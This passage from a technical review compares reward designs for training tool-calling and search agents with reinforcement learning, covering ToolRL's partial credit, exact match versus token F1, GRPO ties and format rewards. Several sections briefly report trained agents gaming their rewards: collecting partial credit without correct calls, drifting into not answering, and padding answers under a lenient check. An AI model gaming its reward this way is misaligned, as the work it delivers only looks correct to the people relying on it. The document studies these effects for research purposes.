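*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed early study of rewards for general tool use. Its models read descriptions of the available tools and select which to call and with what parameters. The researchers took 4,000 examples from three existing datasets and split longer dialogues into single steps. Each example contains the dialogue so far and an annotated reference for the next step. A rollout is therefore one step, and the reward depends on how well the model's calls match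 the reference calls.

The reward has two parts. The format term is 1 if the required markers for reasoning, tool calls and responses appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness term runs from −3 to 3:

correctness = 6 × (points earned ÷ points available) − 3

The points come from three comparisons between the model's calls and the reference. Tool names are worth up to 1 point, calculated as the number of names that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. Parameter names are worth up to 1 point for each reference call, calculated the same way. Each parameter value that matches the reference is worth 1 point.

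Suppose a user asks for flights from Oslo to Rome on 2 May, and the reference answer calls a flight-search tool with three parameters (origin, destination and date). The call is worth up to 5 points: 1 for the tool, 1 for the parameter names and 1 for each of the three values. If the model gets everything right except the date, entering 3 May, it earns 4 points. Its correctness score is then 6 × 4 ÷ 5 − 3 = 1.8, and valid format adds 1, for a total of 2.8 out of a possible 4.

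| Model's call (all in valid format) | Points | Correctness | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Wrong date | 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Date left out | 3.67 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Right tool and parameter names, all values wrong | 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Train search instead of flight search, all parameters right | 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Nothing right | 0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

An all-or-nothing correctness score would treat the last five rows alike. *ToolRL*'s formula separates most of them, but it gives the train search the same score as the flight search with one wrong date. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) identify this as a flaw of adding the parts together, since the parameters mean nothing if the tool is wrong. Their reward gives 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the parameter names are also exactly right, and another 0.3 if the values are right too. The train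 search then earns nothing for correctness, while the flight search with the wrong date earns 0.7.

### The reported gains

Qian and colleagues report that training with this reward raised scores by 17 percentage points over the base models and 15 over supervised training, averaged across three benchmarks and four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The gains varied widely. On API-Bank, a test of tool use in dialogue, the smallest model gained 32.5 points over its starting score and the largest gained 2.2.

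Reinforcement learning's gain over supervised training is partly due to supervised training making the model worse. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-hop questions, supervised training on the same 4,000 examples cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.6% to 30.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 72.0%. The reinforcement-learning model therefore scored 41.6 points above the supervised model but only 2.4 points above the original model.

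A stronger supervised method can outperform GRPO. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*) tested six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For supervised training they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For GRPO they used a reward that, like *ToolRL*'s, gives separate credit for format, tool names and arguments. Supervised training did best in 15 of 18 settings when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, GRPO did best in 29 of 54 settings, with an average lead over supervised training of less than one point.

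*ToolRL*'s two headline figures don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the comparisons either change the training method as well or set a trained model against an untrained one. The ablations are better evidence because they change one part of the reward at a time.

### ToolRL's ablations

Qian and colleagues varied the type of reward, the scale of its parts and its granularity (how finely it grades correctness). They tested these changes on three small models but not on the 7-billion-parameter one. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls.

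| Reward | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| **Type** | | | |
| Added bonus for long reasoning | 33.2% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| Same bonus with a rising target | 28.5% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| **Scale** | | | |
| Equal maximum for format and correctness | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Sudden shift of weight towards correctness | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
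| Gradual shift of weight towards correctness | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| **Granularity** | | | |
| No partial credit within tool or parameter names | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| Parameter names and values as one unit | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| All calls right or no credit | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

The study argues for detailed rewards, but one of the extra terms it tested, the length bonus, clearly did harm. The bonus grew with the model's reasoning up to a target length of 512. Reasoning generally grew longer during training, as intended, especially in the Qwen models. But accuracy fell by 13 points in the smallest model and by 4 in the larger Qwen model, and rose by less than 1 in Llama. The smallest model almost stopped recognising requests for which no tool was suitable, and its accuracy on these fell from 56.4% to 4.5%.

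The scale tests compare relative weights, because GRPO cancels the overall scale of a reward. Giving correctness the same maximum as format lowered accuracy in all three models. Qian and colleagues also tried emphasising format early in training so that the model would learn the easier goal first. Changing the weights abruptly after 30 steps did worse than keeping them fixed, while changing them gradually helped two models and slightly hurt the third. Researchers later reused *ToolRL*'s task to test GDPO, a different way of combining reward terms.

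Replacing partial credit with all-or-nothing credit lowered scores by 9.5 points in the smallest model, 8.2 in Llama and only 1.6 in the larger Qwen model. Qian and colleagues attribute the losses to a sparser learning signal, since a model seldom produces the perfect set of calls needed to earn the reward. The smallest model still wrote ordinary calls almost as well as before but lost most of its ability to reject unsuitable tools. Llama kept that ability but got much worse at ordinary calls.

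Even the strictest version in this test kept the format point and judged each step against a reference instead of waiting for the final result, so it was not a binary outcome reward of the kind used in Search-R1. The ablation supports giving partial credit within a tool call, which is a narrower claim than the general case for shaped rewards.

### Conflicting results at 7 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on *ToolRL*'s 4,000 examples with three different rewards.

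| Reward | API-Bank | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| *ToolRL* | 64.3% | 57.7% |
| Credit for parameters only if the tool is right | 66.7% | 59.6% |

Partial credit raised scores by almost four points on each benchmark, and withholding it when the model chose the wrong tool added about two more. Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a method that selects examples close to the model's current ability and adds some harder ones. The all-or-nothing reward's score rose to 64.8% on API-Bank, just behind *ToolRL*'s 65.3%, but it still trailed by 2.7 points on BFCL. Better example selection thus closed most of the gap on API-Bank, which fits the Tongyi team's emphasis on choosing questions carefully. The reward that checks the tool first still scored highest on both benchmarks, with 72.2% and 62.9%.

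Zhang, Dong and colleagues (*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, 2025) found the opposite with another 7-billion-parameter model. With an all-or-nothing reward that required valid format, the right tool and the right parameters, the model averaged 84.8% on the single-turn parts of BFCL. When they gave 0.2 for valid format and another 0.2 for the right tool name, even if the rest of the call was wrong, the average fell to 82.6%. They suggest that the model learned to earn the partial rewards without getting the whole call right.

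The form of the partial credit may explain the disagreement. Under the scheme that Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested, a call to the right tool earns 0.4 whether one parameter is wrong or all of them are. *ToolRL* gives more credit for each additional correct parameter, so improving a call raises its reward even if some parameters are still wrong. But Zhang, Dong and colleagues also used about 70,000 training examples, compared with 4,000 for *ToolRL*, and left out multi-turn tests, so the disagreement could have another cause.

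### Searching without a reference call

*ToolRL*'s reward requires a correct call to compare with the agent's call at every step. That is reasonable for booking a flight, where the request largely determines the parameters. In open-ended search, many queries can lead to the same fact, and the best next query depends on what the previous one returned.

Suppose the reference for the first step of the fragrance question is a search for "Curious fragrance information", but the agent searches for "singer behind Curious perfume". The search tool has one parameter, so three points are available. The agent earns two of them, because it gets the tool and the parameter name right but not the exact value. Its correctness score is therefore 6 × 2 ÷ 3 − 3 = 1 instead of 3, the same score it would get for a query of random letters.

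Qian and colleagues tested their models on open-ended search by giving them a web search tool for Bamboogle questions and scoring only the final answers. All four models beat their untrained versions, so some of what they had learned from reference tool calls carried over. But the researchers did not repeat their reward granularity test on Bamboogle, so the result does not show whether partial credit caused the improvement.

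A richer reward for search agents requires information beyond the question and final answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues use the hidden names from the program that wrote each question, and Zhang, Lv and colleagues use a second language model to check the cited pages. A team with only questions and final answers lacks those names, and running a second model on every rollout makes training more expensive.

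## Whether a yes-or-no score gives the agent enough to learn from

A team that has only questions and final answers can still give an agent partial credit by replacing exact match with token F1, which scores a nearly correct answer above a completely wrong one. The main argument for this change is that it reduces ties. When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, GRPO has nothing to learn from, and binary rewards cause many such ties when an agent almost always fails or almost always succeeds. However, experiments comparing the two rewards have produced conflicting results, and a team can also reduce ties without giving partial credit.

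### How often groups tie

Suppose an agent answers a question correctly with probability p, and GRPO samples G independent rollouts. The chance that all of them succeed is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. Both cases are ties and they cannot happen together, so the chances add up:

chance of a tie = p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the success rate p is 0.05, all five rollouts in a group get the same score with probability 0.05^5 + 0.95^5, or about 77%, almost always because they all fail. In a group of 16, this still happens 44% of the time. The probabilities are the same when the success rate is 95%, but then the rollouts almost always tie because they all succeed.

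| Success rate on the question | 5 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 95% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% or 95% | 77% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% or 90% | 59% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 20% or 80% | 33% | 17% | 3% | under 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would tie. They also proved that some mixed groups produce stronger updates than others. If k of the G rollouts are correct, the strength of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of five, the standard deviation is 0.4 with one success and 0.49 with two.

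Hard questions need larger groups of rollouts. For a question that the agent answers correctly half the time, a group of 11 gives an average update 95% as strong as an unlimited group would. For a question with a 5% success rate, reaching that level takes 69 rollouts, and a group of eight gives an update only 54% as strong.

Ties can also become more common during training. *What Broke & Why* explains that questions the agent has mastered join the all-correct groups while the hardest ones stay in the all-wrong groups, so fewer questions produce the mixed scores that the agent can learn from. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports an increase in ties among agents that operate mobile apps. It attributes the ties to coarse rewards combined with an increasingly predictable policy, not to binary rewards as such.

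Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that only about 20% of training examples produced rollouts with different rewards, both for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on single-turn tool calls and for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on multi-turn ones. They had already filtered out single-turn examples that were too easy or too hard for the model. In many of the groups with identical rewards, every rollout earned the maximum. Token F1 would not separate these rollouts, because it also gives every fully correct answer a 1.

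Partial credit might help when every rollout in a group fails. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance across training checkpoints. This does not establish that tied scores held the weaker models back, because a better model also fails completely on fewer problems.

The failures in such a group can differ greatly. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts by an agent that could run code. Four used up all 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three used all eight turns and settled on a faulty algorithm. With GRPO, the agent learned nothing from any of them. The paper's own method shows a teacher model what went wrong and trains the agent on the teacher's guidance. Token F1 could not have distinguished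 between the first five attempts, because none of them reached a final answer.

### Exact match comes last in a very small agent

Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards for training Qwen3.5-0.8B: exact match, plain token F1, and token F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a wrong answer in valid format. They trained the model three times with each reward, using groups of five rollouts and changing the random seed that sets question order and rollout sampling. They trained on MuSiQue, a set of hard multi-hop questions, and tested on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks.

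The table gives each run's best average exact-match score up to step 180, the last step that all nine runs reached. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Token F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Token F1 with floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward came last at every seed, even though the test also measured exact match. It came last on token F1 too, and on a looser test that requires only that the answer contain the reference.

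Three seeds are few, and the strength of the evidence depends on which outcomes the test counts. If the three rewards were equally good, exact match would come last at all three seeds with probability (1/3)^3, a p-value of 0.037. Jayadas and colleagues had chosen to test exact match before they saw the results, but they had not predicted that it would do worse. The p-value rises to 0.074 if the test also counts the chance that exact match came first every time, and to 0.111 if it instead counts the chance that any one of the three rewards came last every time.

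The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they used for its reported score. This inflates all the scores and could inflate some more than others. They consider only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and plain F1 at seed 44 to be clearly larger than this effect.

That gap narrowed with more training. Only the seed 44 runs continued to about step 310, and by then exact match had risen from 24.9% to 31.8%. It had overtaken F1 with the floor (30.9%) but not plain F1 (35.2%). Exact match may therefore improve this model slowly at first, and longer runs at the other seeds could have changed the ranking.

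Jayadas and colleagues suspect that ties caused the deficit, but they did not record how much the rewards varied within each group. Their other records make frequent ties almost certain. Early in training at seed 44, 4.5% to 4.8% of rollouts were exact matches. If every question had a success rate of 4.8%, the formula would give ties in 78% of groups of five. Differences in difficulty between questions can only raise that figure, because easy and hard questions both tie more often than the average suggests. Once the success rate reached its peak of 20% to 22%, at least about 30% of groups would still have tied.

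Plain F1 must have produced ties too. At the start of training, at least 72% of rollouts gave no valid answer and earned 0, so at least 19% of groups would have had no valid answers and tied at 0. The exact-match runs had the weakest gradients at every seed, as expected if ties were the cause, but other differences between the rewards could have the same effect.

The test results suggest another explanation, which is that the exact-match agent's main weakness was failing to finish. On the multi-hop benchmarks, 22.8% of its rollouts ended without a usable answer, against 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the exact-match agent was right 38.6% of the time, slightly more often than the others (37.8% and 34.1%), though this comparison is imperfect because each agent finished a different set of questions. Exact match gives 0 both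 to an unfinished rollout and to a finished one with a wrong answer, while token F1 often gives the finished one a little credit. F1 may therefore have helped partly by encouraging the agent to finish.

### An agent that stopped answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite with larger models. They rebuilt Search-R1, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on the same seven benchmarks. Models rewarded for plain token F1 did worse than models rewarded for exact match, even when the test was scored by token F1.

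| Reward | 7 billion, exact match | 7 billion, token F1 | 3 billion, exact match | 3 billion, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 39.1% | 47.1% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Exact match | 42.2% | 49.6% | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| F1+ | 42.9% | 52.5% | 32.1% | 40.0% |

During the F1 runs, the score sometimes fell sharply. The agent answered fewer questions, but the answers it gave were about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They explain that the agent can drift into not answering because a missing answer earns the same 0 as a wrong one.

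This explains how answer avoidance is possible, but not why it affected F1 more than exact match. Exact match also gives 0 to missing and wrong answers, including many that F1 would partly reward, so F1 should make answering more attractive. Jayadas and colleagues, whose plain F1 reward also had no protection against answer avoidance, did not see this collapse in their 0.8-billion-parameter model. They say its trigger remains unknown.

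Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding two small penalties, producing a reward they call F1+:

F1+ = token F1 − 0.1 if the agent never searched − 0.1 if it gave no answer

On the fragrance question, an agent that searches and answers "Houston" earns 0, one that searches but gives no answer earns −0.1, and one that does neither earns −0.2. Agents trained with F1+ kept answering and had higher exact-match scores than agents trained with the exact-match reward, by 0.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.4 at 3 billion. But the researchers did not test the exact-match reward with the same penalties, so the improvement could come from the penalties rather than partial credit.

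The choice of algorithm may help explain why the two studies disagree. Xu and colleagues used PPO for their reward tests, with one rollout per question, so there were no groups of rollouts whose rewards could tie. They therefore tested whether F1 is a better training target, but not whether it helps by breaking ties. Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO with small groups and a weak model, a setting where breaking ties should help a lot. The studies also differ in model generation and training questions, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

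In a separate test, Xu and colleagues kept exact match as the reward and changed the algorithm. GRPO, with five rollouts per question, often collapsed during training, while PPO and the older, simpler REINFORCE remained stable. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO reached 43.3%, compared with 42.2% for PPO and 43.7% for REINFORCE. GRPO can therefore still produce a good agent if a team saves a checkpoint before training collapses.

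This instability may also have sources other than ties. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, traced collapses in Search-R1-style training to mixed groups. In their runs, the probability the model assigned to its own correct rollouts began to fall while the reward was still rising. Later in training, that probability dropped sharply, the updates became very large and the model began to write nonsense.

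Part of the reason is that correct and wrong rollouts often begin in the same way. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong rollouts retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout. GRPO therefore penalized many useful searches. Deng and colleagues added a term to the loss that resists such falls in probability, without changing the outcome reward. Average scores rose over ordinary GRPO by 37% at 7 billion parameters and 45% at 3 billion. They conclude that outcome rewards are sufficient once GRPO is stable. If so, some poor results with exact match may come from a fault in the algorithm that a richer reward only partly hides.

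### A looser binary score

A reward can be less strict than exact match and still be binary. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three answer rewards. One was token F1, and the other two gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Of those two, one used exact match and the other used cover exact match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. The table shows how often each agent's answers contained the reference.

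| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 39.7% |
| Cover exact match | 65.0% | 59.2% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Token F1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 52.8% | 60.6% |

The exact-match reward trailed the F1 reward by almost 21 points, but cover exact match trailed it by only 1.1. This suggests that exact match did worse mostly because it is strict, not because it has only two values. Under the stricter exact-match test, the averages are 36.3% for exact match, 50.5% for cover exact match and 53.0% for F1, so F1's lead over cover exact match is somewhat larger. Cover exact match also encouraged long answers with irrelevant material, since it doesn't penalize extra words as long as the answer contains the reference.

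The size of the exact-match deficit is somewhat uncertain because it comes almost entirely from two of the three datasets, and Song and colleagues compared single runs. They also subtracted 2 for invalid format under every reward, so relative to the range of the answer reward, the penalty was twice as large in the F1 run (0 to 1) as in the binary runs (−1 to 1). Tied rewards within a group are unlikely to explain the result, because their algorithm, Reinforce++, normalises rewards across a whole batch instead of within each question's group.

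A strict score can also leave an agent with nothing to learn from. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about past conversations using notes retrieved from them. They used GRPO with groups of four, the largest that fit on their single GPU. With exact match, the answer reward stayed at 0 for several hundred steps, and the agent could earn only a format bonus of up to 0.2. After they switched to token F1, the average answer reward was 0.23 at step 5.

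The wording of the answers probably contributed to this failure. One of the trained agents correctly named Spotify as a user's music streaming service, but did so in a 14-word sentence. The reference answer is the single word "Spotify", so exact match gives this answer 0 and token F1 gives it about 0.13. He et al. attribute the lack of reward to small groups and note that earlier work used groups of about 128. But if an agent always answers in full sentences, its success rate under exact match is zero, however large the group. Example rollouts with short answers, or a checker that accepts full sentences, might have solved the problem without partial credit.

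Switching to F1 gave the agent a signal to learn from, but its scores improved only slightly. On the two test benchmarks, the best version raised average token F1 from 11.9% to 13.1% and from 14.1% to 15.5%.

### Reducing ties without partial credit

The simplest alternative is to sample more rollouts per question. Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that a group larger than five might have fixed their exact-match runs. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) tested this idea on robots, using a reward that adds a graded score for the quality of each attempt to a binary score for success. Each update used 512 rollouts. The graded score helped most when these were divided into groups of 8, helped less with groups of 16, and made almost no difference with groups of 32, so larger groups provided most of the same benefit. But larger groups also reduce the variety of tasks in each update, since 512 rollouts cover 64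 tasks in groups of 8 and only 16 in groups of 32. The result may not carry over to search agents, whose success rates can be much lower.

DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces tied groups with new ones, can require many extra rollouts when success is rare. Suppose each training batch needs 64 mixed groups, each with five rollouts that include both successes and failures. If every question has a 5% success rate, only about 23% of groups are mixed, so filling the batch takes about 283 groups, or 1,415 rollouts, of which 320 are kept. In a search agent, each rollout may involve several calls to a search engine. Dynamic sampling helped DAPO reach the same accuracy sooner in mathematics, but Liu, Qian and colleagues found that it made tool-calling training significantly slower.

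They had more success skipping examples before sampling. During most of training, if every rollout for an example succeeded in one pass through the data, the chance that all would succeed in the next pass was above 80% for single-turn tasks and above 90% for multi-turn tasks. They therefore skipped examples that the model had recently solved every time. They also used only the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts in each update, because updates took three to five times as much computation as generating rollouts. Together, the two changes made training 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn tasks, measured by the time to reach similar performance.

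Filtering hard questions is riskier. If a team tries each question eight times and removes those with no success, it throws out about 66% of the questions that the agent can answer 5% of the time. These may be the questions it could learn the most from. When Song and colleagues replaced questions that had taken more than 20 attempts to answer correctly with ones that had taken 10 to 20, the average share of answers containing the reference fell from 60.8% to 58.8%. The Tongyi team reduces this risk by regularly checking whether hard questions have become manageable, but this requires a large supply of questions and repeated testing.

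Another option is to save successful rollouts and reuse them when a question produces only failures. Adding one saved success to an all-wrong group makes it mixed, meaning it contains both successes and failures. *DRIFT* (2026) includes a buffer of successes in its method. For groups of eight, it treats success rates between 20% and 80% as the range in which GRPO works reliably, since at least 83.2% of groups there are mixed. Replay is most useful below that range, but the agent has to succeed at least once before there is anything to save, so replay would not have helped He and colleagues' memory agent, which never produced an exact match. An old success may also be very different from what the current policy would write, which makes it harder to learn from safely.

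Some methods keep the tied groups and create a learning signal from something other than the reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one, RL-ZVP, that calculates advantages from how uncertain the policy was about each token. This avoids wasting the rollouts, but uncertainty does not indicate which of several wrong answers is closest to being right.

### Progressive reward shaping

*Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a richer reward with a method for replacing groups with tied scores. The richer reward, progressive reward shaping (PRS), scores basic skills first and adds credit for the answer only once the agent has those skills.

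For short answers, PRS has three parts. The process score is −1 if the program cannot read a tool call, 0 if it can read every call but not the final answer, and 1 if it can read everything. Correct use of all the required markers adds 0.1. If the process score is 1, PRS then adds an answer score between 0 and 1.

The answer score is a version of BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares sequences of up to four words. Standard BLEU penalizes correct answers shorter than four words because they contain no four-word sequences. Zhuang and colleagues therefore compare only sequences that fit within the answer. The table shows their formula applied to the fragrance question, ignoring punctuation.

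| Rollout | Process | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable search call | −1 | 0 | not counted | −1.00 |
| Readable searches, no answer | 0 | 0 | not counted | 0.00 |
| "Houston" | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| "Jackson, Mississippi" | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| "McComb" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.47 |
| "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.10 |

Exact match would score every row 0 except the last. PRS gives most of those rows different scores. Unlike token F1, PRS gives "Jackson, Mississippi" no credit for the answer because no two-word sequence matches. But "Houston" and "Jackson, Mississippi" get the same score, so a group of well-formed wrong answers can still provide no learning signal for GRPO.

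The rival method, Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization (VSPO), replaces tied groups with copies of mixed groups from the same batch, favoring questions with varied rewards and a low average score. Unlike dynamic sampling, it needs no extra rollouts. Zhuang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each combination, using groups of five for GRPO and VSPO, and measured exact match on seven benchmarks.

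| Algorithm | Exact-match reward | PRS |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| VSPO | 39.7% | 41.9% |

Under exact match, VSPO's replacement of tied groups with copies of mixed ones raised the score by only 0.1 points. Changing the reward to PRS raised GRPO's score by 1.4 points and PPO's by 1.1, even though PPO has no groups. Most of the benefit of PRS therefore probably came from something other than breaking ties, such as teaching the agent to complete the task in a readable form. However, VSPO is a weak test of how much ties matter, because the copies restore the batch size without adding new information. The gains are also small, and PRS changes the process, format and answer scores together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of partial credit for the answer.

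Copying groups can also do harm. Zhuang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer merchants' questions on a travel platform, with another language model judging the answers. When they replaced tied groups with random copies at full weight, scores fell from 70.0% to 46.0% on simple questions and from 57.5% to 16.0% on queries containing several questions. VSPO avoids this by giving a question that appears N times a weight of 2 − 1/N instead of N, so it never counts for more than twice its normal weight. With this limit and the preference for more informative questions, the scores rose to 71.3% and 72.5%, respectively.

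## Whether to pay for correct format

Progressive reward shaping gives an agent points for readable tool calls as well as for its answer, and many other rewards include a format term. Format matters because the program around the model can act on its text only by finding markers. If the marker that closes a search query is missing or misspelt, the program runs no search, and in the search agent of Jin, Zeng and colleagues the failed attempt still uses up one of the four actions. An agent that has found McComb but writes it outside the answer markers earns 0, because the scoring program has nothing to compare with the reference.

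A correctness reward therefore already penalizes the worst format errors, and the disagreement is about whether it corrects them quickly enough. If an agent rarely writes a valid search, it rarely gets the passages it needs to earn the reward that would make valid searches more likely.

Format checks can also be stricter than the search program requires. The check in the published code for *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) accepts only one order: reasoning, search, results, more reasoning, and so on until the answer. It rejects a rollout if there is a stray word between two blocks, or if the agent searches again without reasoning first, even if the rollout retrieves the right passages and answers correctly.

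### Four designs, three rollouts

Some teams use no format term, while others reward or penalize format. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a wrong answer in valid format a minimum reward of 0.1. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives −1 to any rollout in invalid format. He and colleagues add a format bonus of up to 0.2 to their memory agent's answer score.

The table compares three rollouts on the fragrance question. The first runs two searches and answers "McComb, Mississippi" in valid format. The second answers "Houston", also in valid format. The third runs the same two searches as the first and puts the right answer between the answer markers, but omits the marker that closes its reasoning. The table uses token F1 as the correctness score throughout and assumes that the broken format earns no bonus. The numbers in brackets are the advantages if these three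 rollouts formed a GRPO group.

| Design | Reward | Right answer, valid format | "Houston", valid format | Right answer, broken format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No term | F1 | 1 (+0.71) | 0 (−1.41) | 1 (+0.71) |
| Floor | F1 if above 0; otherwise 0.1 if format is valid, 0 if not | 1 (+0.71) | 0.1 (−1.41) | 1 (+0.71) |
| Penalty | F1 if format is valid; otherwise −1 | 1 (+1.22) | 0 (0.00) | −1 (−1.22) |
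| Added bonus | F1, plus 0.2 if format is valid | 1.2 (+0.93) | 0.2 (−1.39) | 1 (+0.46) |

Without a format reward, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it follows the required format. Like Search-R1 and Tongyi DeepResearch, *ZeroSearch* (2025) omits the format reward because its model already followed the format.

The floor makes no difference in this group, because GRPO's rescaling cancels the change from 0 to 0.1. It matters when no answer shares a word with the reference. Without the floor, a group with one wrong answer, "Houston", and four unfinished rollouts would tie at 0. With it, the agent learns to finish, and the rescaling makes the 0.1 count as much as a larger gap would. However, the floor replaces F1 instead of adding to it, so when the reference is a single word, a 20-word answer that includes it earns about 0.095, less than the 0.1 for a completely wrong answer.

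With the penalty, a correct answer with a missing marker gets a lower reward than a wrong answer in valid format. *StepSearch* (2025) is milder and gives the correct but badly formatted answer 0, the same as the wrong answer "Houston". *MemSearcher* (2025) also gives it 0 but applies the floor, so "Houston" gets 0.1.

Liu, Yin and colleagues give the format bonus a small fixed weight so that correct tool calls remain the main source of reward. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) follows *ToolRL* in adding a format score of 0 or 1, and it trains a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the practice is not limited to small models. *StateForge* (2026) uses a graded format score, which is the share of tool calls that are valid minus penalties for unreadable output, invalid actions and unfinished rollouts. A valid call still counts if the tool refuses the request, because the task-completion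 score accounts for refusals.

If every rollout in a group breaks the format, each of the four designs usually gives them all the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from this basic mistake. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, ends a rollout at an invalid call and gives it a reward of −1. When every rollout in the group ends that way, each gets a fixed negative advantage (−0.5 for a group of four). The update applies only to the tokens of the failed step, so it doesn't discourage the valid steps before it.

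### An early ablation, by type of model

In May 2025, Jin, Yoon and colleagues compared a reward for exact match alone with one that also scored format. Under the second, a right answer earned 1 in valid format and 1 − λ in invalid format, while a wrong answer earned λ in valid format and 0 in invalid format. They set λ to 0.2 for the models with 3 and 14 billion parameters and 0.4 for those with 7 billion. When λ is 0.4, the agent that wrongly answers "Houston" in valid format earns 0.4, and the one that gives the right answer in invalid format earns 0.6.

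The table shows the average percentage of exact matches on seven benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5 model | Algorithm | Exact match only | With format term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, base | PPO | 30.3 | 38.9 | +8.6 |
| 3 billion, base | GRPO | 31.2 | 38.2 | +7.0 |
| 7 billion, base | PPO | 43.1 | 43.4 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion, base | GRPO | 35.0 | 42.0 | +7.0 |
| 14 billion, base | PPO | 47.9 | 45.9 | −2.0 |
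| 14 billion, base | GRPO | 46.2 | 49.1 | +2.9 |
| 3 billion, instruct | PPO | 32.5 | 33.4 | +0.9 |
| 3 billion, instruct | GRPO | 33.6 | 31.9 | −1.7 |
| 7 billion, instruct | PPO | 38.5 | 37.0 | −1.5 |
| 7 billion, instruct | GRPO | 39.6 | 37.8 | −1.8 |
| 14 billion, instruct | PPO | 43.3 | 45.6 | +2.3 |
| 14 billion, instruct | GRPO | 44.6 | 47.1 | +2.5 |

The format term raised the score in eight of the twelve comparisons reported by Jin, Yoon and colleagues. The average change was +4.0 points for base models and +0.1 for instruct models. These results support their conclusion that the term especially helps base models, but not that it improves performance consistently.

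The pattern of gains at 3 billion parameters fits the mechanical argument. With PPO, the base model improved by about 2 points on each of the three single-hop benchmarks and by 9 to 24 points on the four multi-hop ones, where an agent needs several valid searches in a row. The argument explains the 7-billion-parameter base model less well. That model gained 7 points with GRPO but almost nothing with PPO, so it could evidently learn the format from the exact-match reward alone. The format reward may have helped it mainly by making GRPO more stable.

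The comparison also favours the format term somewhat. The researchers tried four values of λ for each model size and kept the best, while exact match alone has no setting to tune. The exact-match scores at 3 and 7 billion parameters are identical to those in the Search-R1 paper, which suggests that they come from the earlier runs. Either difference could explain a gain of 2 points, but probably not one of 7 or 8. When the researchers varied λ on the 7-billion-parameter base model, a small value had little effect, while a large one sped up learning but lowered the final score.

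### What the floor changed in a very small agent

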